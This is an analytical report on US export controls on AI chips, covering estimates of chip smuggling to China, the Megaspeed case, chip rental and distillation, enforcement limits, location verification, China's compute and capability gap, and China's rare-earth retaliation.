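China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. The figures differ because Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The importer has little reason to hide the server from Chinese customs, because the shipment breaks an American rule, not a Chinese one.

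Lawful goods that pass through a third country also produce such a gap, so it does not prove smuggling. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Nanos and colleagues therefore rely on price. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of roughly $350,000 to $450,000, about the price of a server with eight advanced AI chips and far above that of an ordinary one. Servers with weaker, legal Nvidia chips could account for some of the high prices, and false declarations could push the average up or down.

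SemiAnalysis sells detailed versions of these data, so it gains from interest in the subject, and outsiders cannot check the private sources behind the 1.5-gigawatt figure. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar pattern on a single route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

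| Source | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Extrapolation from known cases |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) | Projection from CNAS's estimate |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Alleged diversions combined with dealers' sales |
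| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | More than $3 billion, through Malaysia only | Customs records |
| Nanos and colleagues | 2026 | At least about $11 billion | Customs records and prices |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Public and private supply-chain data |

A rough conversion makes the SemiAnalysis figures comparable with Epoch AI's. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server, network and cooling is included, and a B200 about 2 kilowatts. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers all of that, it would run about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s with the computing power of 1.7 million H100s. For the 2026 imports, suppose that each server cost $400,000 and held eight B200s:

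$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 ≈ 220,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents

Adding this to Epoch AI's median for the years to 2025 gives nearly 1.2 million, which is within the range that 1.5 gigawatts implies. The estimates are therefore compatible, but both are so uncertain that this is a weak test. It seems safe to say that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents to China. Whether the total is above a million is much less certain.

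### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how long it can take for suspicion to lead to a penalty. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to business filings cited by AsiaOne. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, which is about 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Some of the remaining chips may have been in transit or storage, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them went to China.

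The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) describes what followed, citing an official statement. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The US Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

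Singapore's police investigated Alice Huang over suspected false declarations but found insufficient evidence of an offence. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful".

BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List in late November 2026 (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). License applications to supply them now face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that diversion had happened (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). This lower standard lets BIS act before prosecutors can prove a crime, but the listing still came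 about two years after the investigation began.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

Some restricted chips are smuggled into China. Buyers order servers through shell companies and intermediaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then re-export them without a licence. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, which gives them the computing power without importing the hardware.

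The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked Huang whether anyone was smuggling chips. Huang replied that he "regretfully" believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Decoding Fox News's transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). He blamed "sources of leakages" along a complicated supply chain. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

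In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was doing so, but that recent press reports raised further questions. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That may well be true, but Nvidia also has an interest in saying so because it has customers under investigation.

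Huang told the senators that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He can believe this and still believe that chips are smuggled, if the leaks happen further down the supply chain. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling, and he answered, "Not that I recall." The Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records 18 months earlier, but that request may not have involved him personally.

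### Renting chips abroad

The estimates above exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Megaspeed also openly rented chips to Chinese companies. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how companies like it built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. A developer in China sends its data and code to the data centre over a network, trains the model on the chips there, and downloads the result.

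Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The BIS rule of November 2026 now requires licences for many chips that serve Chinese customers remotely. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia responded quickly by telling its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects.

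The United States has more influence over rented chips than smuggled ones. An operator can cut off a tenant, and a government can order the operator to do so, whereas a smuggled chip in China is out of reach. But once the tenant has downloaded a trained model, the tenant keeps it even if the rental ends.

### Distillation

*Distillation* means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers can include worked reasoning, so the weaker model learns how to approach a problem as well as its solution.

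In January 2025, DeepSeek showed with its own models that training a small model on a stronger model's outputs took less computing power and worked better than training it by large-scale trial and error. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with DeepSeek-R1. One with 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 US mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

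On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common in the industry and is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing systems. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

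Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with US ones. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Developers who use distillation still need chips to train the new model and run it for customers. They also need a stronger model to copy, so distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

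Chip controls cannot stop distillation, since only text crosses the border. The companies that sell access to the models have to detect it by looking for customers who ask unusually many systematic questions.

### Enforcement on a small budget

BIS had fewer than 600 employees in the mid-2020s, who handled every kind of controlled good, from chips to aircraft parts. Its officers made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, visiting foreign buyers to see whether the goods were there and being used as declared. Even a thorough check only shows where the chips are on the day of the visit. In 2023 a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

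According to CNAS, smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement. BIS's total budget was $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked for $313 million for 2026.

The maximum fine, twice the value of the transaction, is large by comparison. CNAS calculates that several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties above $200 million. The difficulty is the low chance of having to pay. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and sells them for $150 million. The profit is $50 million and the maximum fine is $200 million, so the fine outweighs the profit only if the chance of paying it is above:

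50 ÷ 200 = 25 per cent

If the servers sell for twice their cost, the chance of a penalty has to be above 50 per cent to deter smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, and many of those cases never end in a fine. A shell company may have no assets left to seize. Prison is a stronger deterrent for people whom American courts can reach, but many buyers and brokers live elsewhere.

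More money would not solve disagreements within the government. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that his department and others had pressed for action on Megaspeed for months and that Commerce had obstructed them. The Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote the November rule themselves.

Several proposals would shift some of the enforcement work to the industry. CNAS recommends that exporters notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes hands, and that whistleblowers receive rewards. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends certified distributors and approved shipping companies, which would have to report to BIS.

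### Checking where a chip is

*Location verification* would let the owner of a chip prove that it is still in a permitted country. The most promising method uses the speed of light to limit how far away the chip could be. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

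Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply.

Critics cited by CSIS say that users could fool location checks that time a chip's replies by using proxies or artificial delays. A delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. It could therefore defeat a test used only to detect chips in China, but it would not help a smuggler who has to show that a chip is still near Singapore. The more serious attack is to extract the chip's secret key and answer from another machine in Singapore.

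Many data centres keep their chips off the internet for security, and large operators do not run every chip all the time, so a missing reply to a location check is a reason to investigate but not proof of diversion. The check also cannot show who is using a chip, and one that never leaves Singapore can still serve a customer in Beijing.

Location verification looks inexpensive. CSIS estimates that a software update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, although nobody had built that network when CSIS wrote. Nvidia says it has already deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Political objections may be a bigger obstacle. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and other foreign customers might also distrust chips that check in with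 an American company.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips. His version gave companies 180 days to comply and required them to report credible evidence of diversion. The bill was still moving through Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), and had not become law by early December. The chip-tracking requirement in the annual defence bill may now serve much of the same purpose.

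The Remote Access Security Act would address rented chips by amending the 2018 export control law so that BIS could require a licence to use a controlled chip over a network, not only to ship one. The House passed it in January 2026, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation that December. The Act would give BIS clearer authority for the kind of control the agency introduced in November, which companies might otherwise challenge in court.

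## How much have the controls slowed China's AI?

Nobody can directly measure the effect of the US controls, because nobody can observe how China's AI would have developed without them. Comparing China before and after the first rule, in October 2022, doesn't isolate their effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later and US companies then began a data-centre boom that would have widened the gap with China anyway. Chinese developers also have less money, and Brookings lists limited capital alongside the export controls as a reason they are short of computing power. Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, by contrast, make the controls look weaker than they would be with better enforcement.

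People who argue about whether the controls have "slowed" China often mean different things by the word. They may mean that China has less computing power than it otherwise would, that it will reach a given level of AI capability later, or that it will never reach that level. A country with far less computing power can still be only months behind in capability if its engineers use their chips efficiently and copy what works elsewhere. Delaying dangerous capabilities could be enough for an agreement meant to gain time, but a lasting ban would have to prevent them entirely.

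### Computing power

The evidence is clearest for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. The researchers estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each of its sources, and from that how many chips it could finish. They then used TPP to convert each type of chip to H100-equivalents. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million:

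880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent

Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Huawei's share is only 6 per cent. The comparison probably favours Huawei, because it uses theoretical peak speeds, and Huawei's chips fall further short of those speeds because their software is less mature. But it leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba.

China's stock of chips is larger than Huawei's output suggests, because Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips legally for years and still get smuggled ones. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US lead in total AI computing power at nine to one. The writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

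A rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimates gives a similar result. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a third of China's total, which implies that China had about 2 million by the end of 2025. It also estimates that Google owns around 5 million, or a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. If these estimates are right, China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and less than half as much as Google.

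Some counts make the gap look much smaller. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports an estimate by Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering that China has 21 per cent of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent. He seems to be counting computing of every kind. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) finds a similar ratio for the power capacity of data centres, with over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. But many data centres run websites and payment systems, and a gigawatt of Chinese AI chips does less computing than a gigawatt of Nvidia's.

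All these totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips would be needed to supply the AI that people in China use. The result depends mainly on the share of China's chips that are working at a given moment, which the article puts at 10 to 30 per cent. Meeting the same demand would take three times as many chips at 10 per cent as at 30.

Satellite images provide a better check on individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings' computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming four months between sale and use.

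The estimate for Horinger was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The top of the interval would be about 12 per cent. In a broad search, the researchers found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing two sites is a poor guide to national totals, but large sites matter for training because chips are easier to coordinate when they are close together.

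Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the computers at Huawei's Horinger site use 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's B200 uses about the same amount of power but does more than twice the work of an H100. China has abundant electricity, so if it had more chips, it could make up for their inefficiency by running more of them. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

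It is harder to say how much of the national gap comes from the controls. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025. If these two companies were typical, and Chinese companies could have bought the same chips at the same prices, this difference in spending alone would have given the United States a lead of about 4.5 to one. The controls would then account for roughly a further factor of two, bringing the lead to nine to one. This calculation is crude, and Alibaba might have spent more if it could have bought better chips.

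### Why China can't simply make more chips

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It uses deep ultraviolet machines instead and prints each fine layer in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20 per cent denser than N+3. Epoch AI expects China's own extreme ultraviolet machines to arrive after 2030.

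Huawei has had to design around these limits. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The 950 uses two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 each in the earlier 910C. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain a fault, and SMIC's manufacturing produces more faults than TSMC's. TSMC reportedly made many of the pieces in the 910C.

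In 2026, however, Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the US controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its supply in 2026. It estimates that the 1.5 million Ascend chips will get their memory from these sources:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
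| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's or less through 2028. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding fast, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's chips are also improving. For each gigabyte of memory, they have 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei's in 2026 and would have 9 times as much in 2028. Multiplying the two advantages gives the overall gap:

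2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is less than Nvidia's estimated output in 2026.

For an AI ban, the absolute number of chips matters more than the ratio. A 200-fold gap in 2026 would still leave Huawei making about 115,000 H100-equivalents that year from Chinese memory alone. That would be enough for more than 50 simultaneous training runs like DeepSeek-R1's, at 2,000 H100s each. Controls can therefore keep China far behind in commercial competition while still leaving it with far more chips than a strict ban could allow.

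Chinese chips have been more useful for running finished models than for training new ones. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But in December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

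DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version with high-bandwidth memory, at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). By Epoch AI's estimates, that is half the 950DTs Huawei can make in 2026 and would give DeepSeek about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

Training on Chinese chips may be improving too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. But *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia still dominated the training of China's most advanced models in July 2026, even though Chinese companies had over half of the country's AI chip market.

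### How many months behind?

Analysts usually measure capability gaps by how long one group of models takes to match another group's score on the same tests. Most published measures compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this comparison is a reasonable proxy for the gap between China and the United States, although some Chinese models are also closed.

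Epoch AI compares the two groups on an index that combines many tests. Two online analyses, *How far behind are open models?* and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, use other tests. Wang judges the leading laboratories overall.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, recent models | About 2 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
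| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Freedom Frequency | US and Chinese laboratories, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions that have never been online. The longer lag on private tests therefore suggests that public scores make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are.

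The two online analyses also disagree about the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap, nearly 10 months, with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds the narrowest gap around DeepSeek-R1, one month later. R1 was a reasoning model and much better at mathematics than V3, so the choice of tests and models could explain much of the disagreement. Because the analyses disagree, the published lags can't show whether the controls have become more or less effective.

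The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. By 3 December it led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That ranking alone does not show how many months separate it from the best US models.

Delays at US companies can also shorten the measured lag, even if nothing changes in China. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026.

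A large gap in computing power can produce a lag this short because both sides keep improving. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and that the Chinese laboratory's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. Its effective computing power then grows by 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 times a year, and the time it needs to make up a factor of 3.5 is:

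ln 3.5 ÷ ln 7.5 ≈ 0.62 years, or about 7 months

If the controls account for a factor of two, as in the crude comparison of spending above, their share of the delay is:

ln 2 ÷ ln 7.5 ≈ 0.34 years, or about 4 months

These assumptions are too rough to treat the result as a measurement. The calculation also ignores distillation, which shortens the lag, and the extra experiments that labs with more chips can run, which lengthen it. Still, a delay of a few months is plausible, while a delay of several years would be hard to reconcile with the lags in the table.

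There is little sign that the controls have permanently kept any capability from China. Wherever tests have measured a lag, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, eventually reached the level tested. The controls may do more to limit how widely China can use its models, since serving millions of customers also takes chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match US ones in 2025 but that the United States would keep a large lead in total computing power. Parrack argues that even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. That advantage would matter a great deal in an economic or military contest, but much less if a single copy of a forbidden system could cause a catastrophe.

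### Studies of the controls' effects

The most detailed recent study is of software developers. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked at the weeks around four US policy dates: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted "forks", the copies developers make of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. To allow for wider trends, they compared China with the United States and language-model projects with other projects.

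Around these dates, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra copy of each project every eight weeks. Jin and colleagues think that uncertain access to foreign technology made open models more attractive in China, because developers could run and modify them locally.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers inferred each developer's country from the time of day. If they used Universal Time, as GitHub's records do, their "Chinese" hours include most of the European working day. DeepSeek also released V3 within weeks of the December 2024 rule, which could have attracted developers to language models even without the rule.

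Jin and colleagues also found that, after the 2022 controls, China's output of papers on using less computing power grew relative to the United States'. Chip shortages could explain this, but the comparison uses the number of papers, not their share of all AI research, so the increase could partly reflect the general growth of Chinese research.

Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), whom Jin and colleagues cite, found signs that US restrictions had pushed China towards domestic technology. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) examines the performance gaps that could result from denying Nvidia's chips to other countries. These gaps help to show how large China's handicap could be, but Chinese developers can reduce it by smuggling or renting chips, or by making better use of those they have. None of these studies estimates how many months the controls have set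 China back.

### Will the effect grow?

Defenders of the controls argue that it is too early to judge them. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's chip shortage to worsen because its demand for computing power is growing exponentially. Defenders also say that early loopholes hid the controls' effect. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the models that did most to make the controls look futile, ran on H800s that Nvidia had sold legally. Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026 also relies heavily on silicon from TSMC and foreign memory that Chinese companies obtained earlier.

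If this argument is right, Huawei's production should fall or grow slowly once the foreign memory runs out, until Chinese memory makers catch up. Nvidia's lead in the speed of individual chips should also grow. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about 7 times as fast as Huawei's to 17.5 times as fast in 2027. China's lag in AI capability should then grow too, unless distillation or better algorithms compensate. The lag has not clearly grown so far, but developers trained the models of 2026 partly on chips acquired in earlier years.

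China's weak orders for the H200 are hard for defenders of the controls to explain. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. That fits Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's output will still be around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory. A country with a severe shortage should have been eager to buy. Yet by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China under licence, and Hart reports that Chinese buyers were avoiding US chips even when licences were available.

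China is probably still short of chips, despite the weak orders. Buyers still pay smugglers' markups, and Epoch AI reports that Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Buyers may have ordered little because they disliked the licence conditions, because they feared that Washington would change its mind again, or because their own government discouraged them. Some could also get better chips by smuggling or renting.

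### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics say the controls force China to solve the problems that make it dependent on the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by making engineers use their chips more efficiently. It also cites a warning from CSIS that Chinese companies are redesigning their products to avoid American parts, which would make the controls less effective over time.

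China was trying to become self-sufficient well before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and another of about 204 billion in 2019. Jin and colleagues note that the 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans, covering 2016 to 2025, made technological self-reliance a national priority. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 in 2019, and SMIC was already making a simple 7-nanometre chip for Bitcoin mining by mid-2022. US restrictions on Huawei may have encouraged some of the later projects, but they can't explain the 2014 fund.

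The controls may still have sped up the growth of China's chip industry. China's third chip fund, in 2024, was much larger than the earlier ones, at 344 billion yuan. The bigger change may have been among private buyers. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to choose slower chips with worse software. Now they buy Chinese chips and report problems to the makers. Epoch AI thinks this could help Huawei improve its software faster, though the process is at an early stage. Hart reports that China plans to invest $532 billion over five years and reach 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030. If that target refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 10 million H100s, less than half the computing capacity Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026.

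Chinese chip companies' growing share of their home market is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fall in Nvidia's sales would have raised their share even if they had sold no more chips. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US restrictions. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei producing less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia a year later.

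The critics seem to be right that restrictions on finished chips have given Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. But restrictions on equipment and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. Controls on chips alone would therefore be more likely to backfire than controls that also cover the machines and parts needed to make them.

The H200 is also a test of the claim that selling American chips would slow China's efforts to replace them. The United States offered a much better chip than the H20, but few Chinese companies bought it. Earlier controls may have already convinced China that it could not depend on American suppliers, as critics of the controls would expect, or China might have favoured its own industry even without them. Either way, the episode suggests that relaxing the controls now would do little to stop China from replacing American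 chips.

The cost to US companies is easier to see. Geopolitechs reports that Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, and that it sold no H20s in China that quarter. But its revenue from data-centre computing was $33.8 billion, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Strong demand elsewhere has so far made up for the lost sales. If that demand fell, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to lobby against the controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a CSIS study of thirty companies that found no harm to innovation from the controls.

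## What can a powerful target do in return?

China depends on foreign chips, but it supplies minerals that other countries need. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also produces 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In 2025 China restricted some of these exports during a trade dispute, and the United States eventually suspended one of its own export controls.

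Rare earths are 17 metallic elements. Manufacturers use several of them to make strong magnets for car motors, wind turbines, missiles and chipmaking machines. Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium keep the magnets working at high temperatures. US imports of rare-earth metals and compounds were worth less than $200 million in 2024. But a carmaker can't finish a car without the magnets, so a shortage can stop production worth far more than the minerals.

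### The magnet shortage of 2025

China first retaliated directly against US chip controls in December 2024. A day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

In April 2025, China responded to President Trump's new tariffs on most of the world two days after he announced them by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. It also barred 16 US organisations from receiving Chinese *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and put 11 on an "unreliable entity list" that stopped them from trading with China or making new investments there.

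The licence requirement covered exports to every country. Chinese officials examined applications one at a time, and shipments fell while buyers waited. In May 2025 China exported about three-quarters fewer rare-earth magnets than a year earlier. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for about a week because it ran short of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan. A European association of car-parts makers said several factories had shut down and China had approved only about a quarter of the applications. Japanese and European companies therefore suffered from a dispute Washington had started. Members of an AI agreement could face the same problem if they restricted trade with China, since China could target the members least committed to the restrictions.

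The United States responded in late May by restricting sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. After talks in London in June, China promised to approve magnet exports faster, and the United States lifted the new restrictions within weeks. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China was also part of the magnet deal. US officials had previously said the H20 was not up for negotiation.

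### The October controls and the truce

At the end of September 2025, BIS introduced its affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which covered five more elements as well as processing equipment and technology. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that China also restricted some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

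The biggest change was that China claimed authority over goods made abroad, much as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of a product's value. For a $30,000 industrial robot, the threshold would be:

$30,000 × 0.001 = $30

Chinese officials would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. They would normally refuse exports to foreign organisations on China's control lists, or to companies at least half owned by those organisations. China had copied this ownership test from one that BIS had just introduced.

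Nobody knows how well China could have enforced its rule for foreign-made goods, which it suspended before the rule was due to take effect in December 2025. Chinese officials would have had to trace small amounts of metal through several countries. But they could have threatened to cut off manufacturers that refused to cooperate, just as BIS can cut off a chip factory from American machines.

Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff and new controls on software. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. China suspended the October controls for a year, and in November it also suspended the gallium ban. The deal also covered tariffs, port fees and farm goods, so the affiliates rule was only part of what China received for suspending its mineral controls.

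BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the suspension would save exporters 245 licence applications over the year. This probably understates the rule's effect on China, because many exporters would have stopped selling to the affected companies without applying for a licence.

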